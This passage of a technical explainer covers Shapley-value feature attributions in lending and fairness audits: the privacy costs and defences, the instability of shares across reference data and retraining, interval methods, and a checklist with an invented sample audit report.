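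|---|---|---|---|
| White | 27,816 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Black | 3,124 | below 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,039 | below 0.0001 | 0.07 |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 311 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Other | 271 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Simply substituting values into the formula doesn't reproduce the published figures, and those figures may understate the problem. Both columns still show that the loss is negligible for large groups and much higher for the two smallest.

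Whether noise of 0.005 matters depends on the size of the influence. It would hardly affect the 0.09 that marital status contributes to the gap between men and women in the Adult data, but it would be about half the size of race's influence on the racial gap in the arrests data, which is about 0.01.

Publishing figures for every feature requires more noise than publishing just one. Each figure weakens the privacy guarantee, and by the simplest accounting their ε values add up. The Adult dataset has 13 features in this study, so keeping the total at ε = 1 leaves 1/13 for each feature and makes the noise 13 times larger. The noise scale would be about 0.002 for women and about 0.084 for the group of 311, which is nearly as large as the influence of marital status.

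Sampling also protects privacy, because an attacker can't be sure that a given person's record was used. Datta and colleagues cite a theorem showing that running a calculation with ε = 1 on a random 10% of the records gives an overall ε of 0.2. But the sample would include only about 31 of the 311 people, which makes the sensitivity ten times higher. Achieving ε = 0.2 with all 311 records would take only half as much noise.

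An auditor could instead combine the two smallest groups into one of 582 people, which, by direct substitution, would reduce the loss to about 0.23. But the combined figure would hide any difference in how the lender treats the two groups, so it could miss discrimination against one of them. A strict privacy guarantee therefore makes discrimination hardest to measure for the smallest minorities.

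### Defences and their cost in explanation quality

Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025), in *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested three defences against Duddu and Boutet's attack: training the model on synthetic data, training it with differential privacy, and adding noise only to its explanations. The tests covered SHAP, LIME and two gradient-based methods on four datasets about income, credit, reoffending and hospital readmission.

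| Defence | Tests in which the attack became less successful | Change in attack success with SHAP | Effect on model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic training data | 48% | −2% to +4% | up to 12 points lower |
| Differentially private training | 44% | −7% to +2% | 6 to 37 points lower |
| Noise on the explanations | 93% | up to −49% | none |

Adding noise to the explanations was the only defence that worked consistently. With SHAP, the best version of the noise lowered attack success by 49% for sex in the Adult data but by only 13% for sex in the credit data, where the attack was already weak. The type of noise made little difference.

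The experiments with differentially private training did not test useful models. On Adult, these models were about 76% accurate in most settings, which a model could achieve by predicting a low income for everyone. On COMPAS and the hospital data, their accuracy was also close to that of always giving the same answer. The attack still often worked about as well as before, so even a model that has learned almost nothing can produce explanations that depend on people's inputs.

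The noise seemed to do little harm to the explanations. Allana and colleagues measured faithfulness, for example by checking whether replacing the values of features with larger scores changes the output more. Most of these measures stayed close to their original level. But they did not test whether people would still see the same main reasons for a decision. Independent noise also violates the efficiency axiom, because the noisy shares no longer add up to the right total.

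If a service adds fresh noise every time it explains the same decision, an attacker may be able to remove some of the noise by averaging the explanations. Averaging 100 of them reduces the typical error to a tenth. The service can prevent this by storing the first noisy explanation and returning it each time, but then it has to protect the stored copies.

A defence against one attack may not work against another. In *DeepLeak* (2026), Oksuz and colleagues limited or masked explanations from 15 methods, or added noise to them. These changes reduced leakage about which examples were in the training set by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations became at most 3.3% less useful on average. The study used images and did not test whether the same changes prevent an attacker from recovering someone's inputs.

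Protecting only a model's predictions is not enough, because its explanations can also reveal who was in the training data. MemGuard, an older defence, alters confidence scores to hide this information. Oksuz and colleagues report that attacks using explanations from SHAP and three other methods still had an AUC between 0.872 and 0.885 against it, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

Developers can also change the model so that its explanations disclose less. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025) propose this for smart homes in *Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization*. Their training objective includes the entropy of the SHAP values, which measures how evenly the credit is spread. Spreading credit evenly would not be enough for a linear model, because anyone who knows a feature's coefficient and average can still work out its value from any exact, non-zero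 interventional share.

Ordinary security measures address stolen explanations more directly and don't distort the shares. Oksuz and colleagues recommend encryption, restricted access, audit logs and limits on how long a company keeps explanations. Luo and colleagues suggest extending the right to be forgotten to explanations. None of these measures helps once an applicant has passed the explanation on, which they may need to do to get advice on contesting a refusal.

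## How stable are the shares, and what should a report state?

The same applicant can receive different shares even when everyone agrees on the value function, depending on the people in the reference data, the training run that produced the model, and how much data the analyst had to estimate each coalition's worth.

### Comparing an applicant with different people

Merrick and Taly argue in *The Explanation Game* (the 2019 paper, not the 2025 one) that a Shapley explanation compares a prediction with other predictions, so the analyst should choose reference data that fit the question. They trained a five-feature model to predict default on LendingClub loans. One borrower had a high income but a predicted default risk of 0.28, too high for a lender that accepts only the 15% of applications with the lowest predicted risk. The table shows this borrower's interventional shares with two sets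 of reference data.

| Reference data | Average prediction | Recently opened accounts | Address | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The first row shows why this borrower's predicted risk is higher than the average applicant's. The lender refuses 85% of applications, so most of those applicants were refused too. The second row shows why the lender refused this borrower when it accepted others. The average prediction for accepted applicants is 0.09 lower than for all applicants, so there is 0.09 more to divide among the features. About 0.07 of that goes to the debt-to-income ratio, credit score and income. Someone who saw only the first row would wrongly conclude that these three features had nothing to do with the refusal.

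A share can even change sign when the comparison group changes. In the earlier linear example, an income of $40,000 had a share of +20 points compared with the average applicant. If approved applicants earn $45,000 on average, the same income has a share of 2 × (40 − 45) = −10 points compared with them.

Merrick and Taly suggest explaining a B+ grade by comparing the work with submissions that got an A− rather than with the whole class. Similarly, a rejected loan applicant may learn more from a comparison with people who only just qualified than from one with everyone the lender approved.

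An average over the reference data can also hide large effects. In a model of hourly bike rentals, the time of day had an average share of only 3 in a prediction of 210 rentals, because its positive and negative shares cancelled out. It had the largest share of any feature, positive or negative, in more than 60% of the comparisons with individual reference rows. In a model of high incomes, capital gains had an average share of −0.03 for one person. Most of that came from comparisons with 4.4% of the reference rows, where capital gains had an average share of −0.70.

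These separate comparisons also make it possible to estimate the error from using a random sample of reference rows. An interventional share is the average of its baseline shares, so its 95% confidence interval is

average ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the baseline shares)/√(number of rows)

With 100 reference rows, the interval for the time of day's share ran from −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain. With the full test set, it ran from 0.0 to 5.1. Neither interval shows whether the analyst sampled from the right population.

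Whoever supplies the reference sample can make a protected attribute look less important than it is, so the auditor should choose the sample, not the lender. A sound procedure is to draw it at random from the complete application records, using a rule the auditor writes down before seeing any shares. An auditor who must use the lender's sample should disclose this and draw weaker conclusions.

### Retraining the model

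Two training runs on the same data can produce equally accurate models that rely on correlated features to different degrees. *The Attribution Impossibility* turns this observation into a theorem about ranking features by importance, such as the average size of their shares. It defines three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
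- It is stable if it stays the same for every model the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that for two correlated features, such as income and savings, some training runs produce models that rely more on income and others produce models that rely more on savings. No ranking can then be complete, stable and faithful. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features above the other, say income above savings. A stable ranking keeps that order for every model, so it is not faithful to the models that rely more on savings.

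The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, so the practical question is how often the assumption holds. There is reason to expect it to hold for boosted trees, because each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree happens to split on income, less remains for savings to explain. In an idealised calculation, the feature used first receives 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much importance as the other, or 5.3 times as much when the correlation ρ is 0.9. In simulations at that correlation, it had only 1.3 to 2.5 times as many splits, depending on the depth of the trees. Random forests grow their trees independently, so the imbalance shrinks as they add more trees.

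Suppose an audit flags postcode as a proxy for race if it ranks above income. If the two features are highly correlated and about equally important on average across training runs, each is equally likely to rank higher in any one run. A single audit therefore flags postcode about half the time, and audits of two separately trained models give different results about half the time.

Correlation between two features does not by itself make their ranking unstable. In simulated credit data, income and credit score had a correlation of 0.98, but one clearly mattered more, and their order was the same in all 25 models.

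*The Attribution Impossibility* concludes that SHAP audits for proxy discrimination are "provably unreliable" when features are correlated, which is too broad. Two auditors who calculate exact shares for the same deployed model with the same reference data get the same ranking, and it correctly describes that model. Chance affects which model the lender ended up with, so the result matters when an auditor draws conclusions about a lender's training procedure from one model, or compares this year's model with last year's. A ranking is also a poor test for discrimination, since the gap between groups may be the same whichever of two proxies ranks first.

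The theorem also applies to conditional shares if the two features have equal effects and symmetrical positions in the causal graph. But a change in their order may hardly matter, because nearly identical features have similar conditional shares whichever one the model uses. At a correlation of 0.98, for example, the shares might change only from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51.

The paper's simulations give conflicting results on how different the effects must be for a stable order. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference in effects of 0.2, the order reverses 48% of the time in one table and never in another.

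### Averaging over models

DASH, the proposed remedy, trains many models with different random seeds and averages each feature's importance over them. Equally important features are then approximately tied, so the ranking is more stable but no longer complete. The paper recommends at least 25 models and states that this reduces reversals to below 1%.

That figure comes from simulated data. With 25 models, reversals on the German Credit data fell from 40% to 0% for one pair of features. But for the least stable pair in a breast cancer dataset, the order still reversed about 30% of the time, compared with 45% for single models. In a Taiwanese credit card dataset, the order of two monthly bill amounts reversed 16% of the time. The two breast cancer features differed by only about 4% in average importance, so reporting them as a tie would lose almost no information.

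Averaging attributions over retrained models describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but an applicant wants to know why one particular model refused them. In a simulation with five correlated income features, 43% of 6,602 refused applicants would have received a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used. Averaging gave each applicant a stable answer, but the average may point to a feature that the deployed model hardly used, and US law requires lenders to disclose the main reasons for a refusal. A lender should explain the model that made the decision and use the retrained models to show how much the explanation depends on chance.

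### How often real data meet the conditions

*The Attribution Impossibility* surveys 77 public datasets, with 20 boosted-tree models trained on each. It counts a dataset as unstable if at least three of the 20 models disagree with the others about the order of at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 40 of the 43 with 20 or more features.

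This standard is easy to meet, because 20 features form 190 pairs and one unstable pair is enough. Individual pairs were often stable. A separate test on the Adult dataset found 10 unstable pairs out of 91. In 32,581 LendingClub loans, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important. The German Credit pair that reversed 40% of the time was job type and telephone ownership, neither of which was among the four most important features.

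It is even rarer for models to split almost evenly over which of two features is more important. The researchers compared 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. In about half of the pairs, the difference in importance was small relative to its variation between training runs. Even for these pairs, on average only 18% of models put the features in the less common order.

Most datasets with many features therefore contain some pair of features whose order is unreliable, but an auditor should not assume that a particular proxy is in such a pair. The paper provides a test that needs only five retrained models. The auditor divides the average difference between two features' importance by its standard error across the models and treats their order as unsettled if the result is below 1.96.

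### What the intervals cover

Two methods from 2026 put intervals around shares, but they measure different things. Gnasso's confidence intervals are for a feature's conditional importance across a whole population. The total to divide is the variance of the model's output, as in Ruess's game. The intervals account for the error from sampling people rather than observing the whole population. The method assumes that the analyst has estimated the dependence among the features well enough that the remaining error is negligible.

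In simulations with 500 people and independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true importance 91% to 96% of the time. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage for those features fell to 73% and 68%, and larger samples did not solve the problem. In such cases, Gnasso recommends using a more robust estimate of the error or reporting a single importance for the group of correlated features. Grouping also helps when a model is retrained, because highly correlated features are the most likely to change places.

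These intervals don't cover retraining or explanations for individual people. An importance significantly above 0 also doesn't mean that the model uses the feature. In one simulation, an unused feature that was correlated with a used one had a significant conditional importance in all 60 runs.

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calculates ranges for one person's shares. Each leaf of a decision tree predicts the proportion of positive cases among the training examples that reached it. If 2 of 5 examples were positive, the prediction is 0.40, and one more example with an unknown outcome would put it between 0.33 and 0.50. In a leaf with 20 positive examples out of 60, the range would be only 0.33 to 0.34. The analyst chooses how many unknown examples to add, and the method finds the lowest and highest share that any placement of them among the leaves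 could produce.

For one patient whom a tree classified as non-diabetic, blood glucose had a share of −0.137 and body mass index a share of −0.130. With two added examples, the size of the glucose share ranged from 0.133 to 0.141, and that of the body mass index share from 0.122 to 0.135. These ranges overlap, so the order of the two features is uncertain. Age, whose share ranged in size from 0.053 to 0.073, was clearly less important than either. Ranges can overlap even when the order never changes, because the two extremes may require different placements of the added examples. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend calculating a range for the difference between two shares when their order matters.

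These ranges have no stated probability of containing a true value. They also keep the tree's splits fixed, although a new training run could change those splits. The table compares the methods.

| Method | Variation it covers | What it keeps fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals for reference sampling | Random choice of reference rows | The model and the population the rows come from |
| Intervals for conditional importance | Random choice of people | The model and the assumed type of dependence among features |
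| Interval-valued SHAP | A few extra training examples in the leaves | The splits in the trees and the reference data |
| Comparison of retrained models | Chance in training | The training procedure and the value function |

None of them covers the choice of value function. An analyst who is unsure about it has to calculate the shares both ways.

### What to state in a report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which rankings for the same prediction had a median correlation below 0.5, and they argue that such disagreements often come from choices that users rarely see. The checklist includes stating these choices. The value function and the reference are essential for Shapley shares. The other choices, such as the path along which a method adds up gradients, mostly concern other kinds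 of attribution.

An audit with Shapley values should state at least six things:

- The question. Explaining one refusal, explaining a gap between groups and predicting the effect of removing a feature require different calculations.
- The total divided. This could be a score, a probability, a yes-or-no decision or a gap, and the report should give its size and the reference value.
- The value function, written as a formula, with a list of the players. Names are not enough. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends "marginal" values for questions about a model and "interventional" ones for questions about a system with known causal relations. Its "marginal" is what most other work calls interventional, and its "interventional" is the causal value function.
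- The reference data, including how many people they cover, how the analyst selected them and who supplied them.
- The estimator, including the software version, its settings, the number of sampled coalitions and any method for estimating conditional distributions.
- The uncertainty, with the sources of variation that each interval covers and the results of any retraining.

Readers can still misunderstand a report that includes all of this. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. Age has a share of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and 0 for a 53-year-old. The doctor may conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the first patient were older. That conclusion follows if the model adds up separate effects of each feature. Otherwise, changing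 the patient's age can also change the other features' shares, and the predicted risk may fall.

Under the proposed Explanation Card, the provider of the explanation must work out which conclusions are valid. For SHAP, the card defines a group of similar patients, based on the 50 nearest neighbours. It plots these patients' ages against the share attributed to age, with a line that estimates the effect of age on the prediction. Two dotted lines show the smallest and largest changes in the prediction when the model receives a different age for each patient. The doctor can read the plot as a guide to how the prediction changes with age only if the dotted lines are close together.

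Günther and colleagues suggest that the cards could help providers comply with Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into certain regulated products. Because the provider writes the card and benefits if it is reassuring, an auditor should recalculate at least some of its figures.

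### A sample report

Suppose a lender uses the following model, with income and account balance in thousands of dollars:

score = 525 + income + balance + 4 × years in current job

The lender approves scores of 590 or more. In one quarter, 400 men and 400 women applied. The men averaged an income of 42, a balance of 20 and 7 years in the job, which gives an average score of 615. The women averaged 30, 10 and 5, which gives an average score of 585. One refused applicant had an income of 30, a balance of 9 and 3 years in the job, which gives a score of 576. The 480 approved applicants averaged 45, 22 and 8, which gives an average score of 624.

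An auditor could report on the gap and the refusal as follows. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Gap between men and women | One refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which features produce the gap in average scores? | Why is this score lower than those of approved applicants? |
| Total divided | 615 − 585 = 30 points | 576 − 624 = −48 points |
| Value function | Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) given male] − E[f(x_S, X_R) given female] | Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)] − 624 |
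| Players | Income, balance, years in job | Income, balance, years in job |
| Reference data | All 800 applicants, extracted by the auditor from the lender's records | All 480 approved applicants, from the same records |
| Estimator | Exact formula for linear models | Exact formula for linear models |
| Shares | Income 12, balance 10, years in job 8 | Income −15, balance −13, years in job −20 |
| Sampling error (95%) | Income ±2, balance ±2, years in job ±3, total ±5 | None, because the calculation uses every approved applicant |
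| Retraining (25 models) | Income ahead of balance in 16 models and behind in 9; their combined share stayed between 20 and 24 | Not tested |
| Supported conclusion | Income and balance together account for about 22 of the 30 points | Time in the job accounts for the largest part of the difference |
| Unsupported conclusion | That men and women have equal outcomes because sex is not an input | That the applicant needs 48 more points |

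The earlier formula for linear models gives years in the job 4 × (7 − 5) = 8 points of the gap. The reference data cancel out of this calculation, but they affect the applicant's shares. If the applicant were compared with all 800 applicants, whose average score is 600, the shares would be −6, −6 and −12.

The margins of error for the gap are based on treating the 800 people as a sample of the lender's future applicants. If incomes have a standard deviation of 15 within each group, the margin for income's share is 1.96 × 15 × √(1/400 + 1/400), or about 2 points. Income and balance are highly correlated in this example and their order changes when the model is retrained, so the report gives one combined figure for them and does not name either as the main cause.

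The refused applicant is 48 points below the average approved applicant but 14 points below the cutoff. With this model, an extra $14,000 in the account would be enough for approval if the other two entries stayed the same. The applicant can work that out from the formula and the cutoff, without using the shares.
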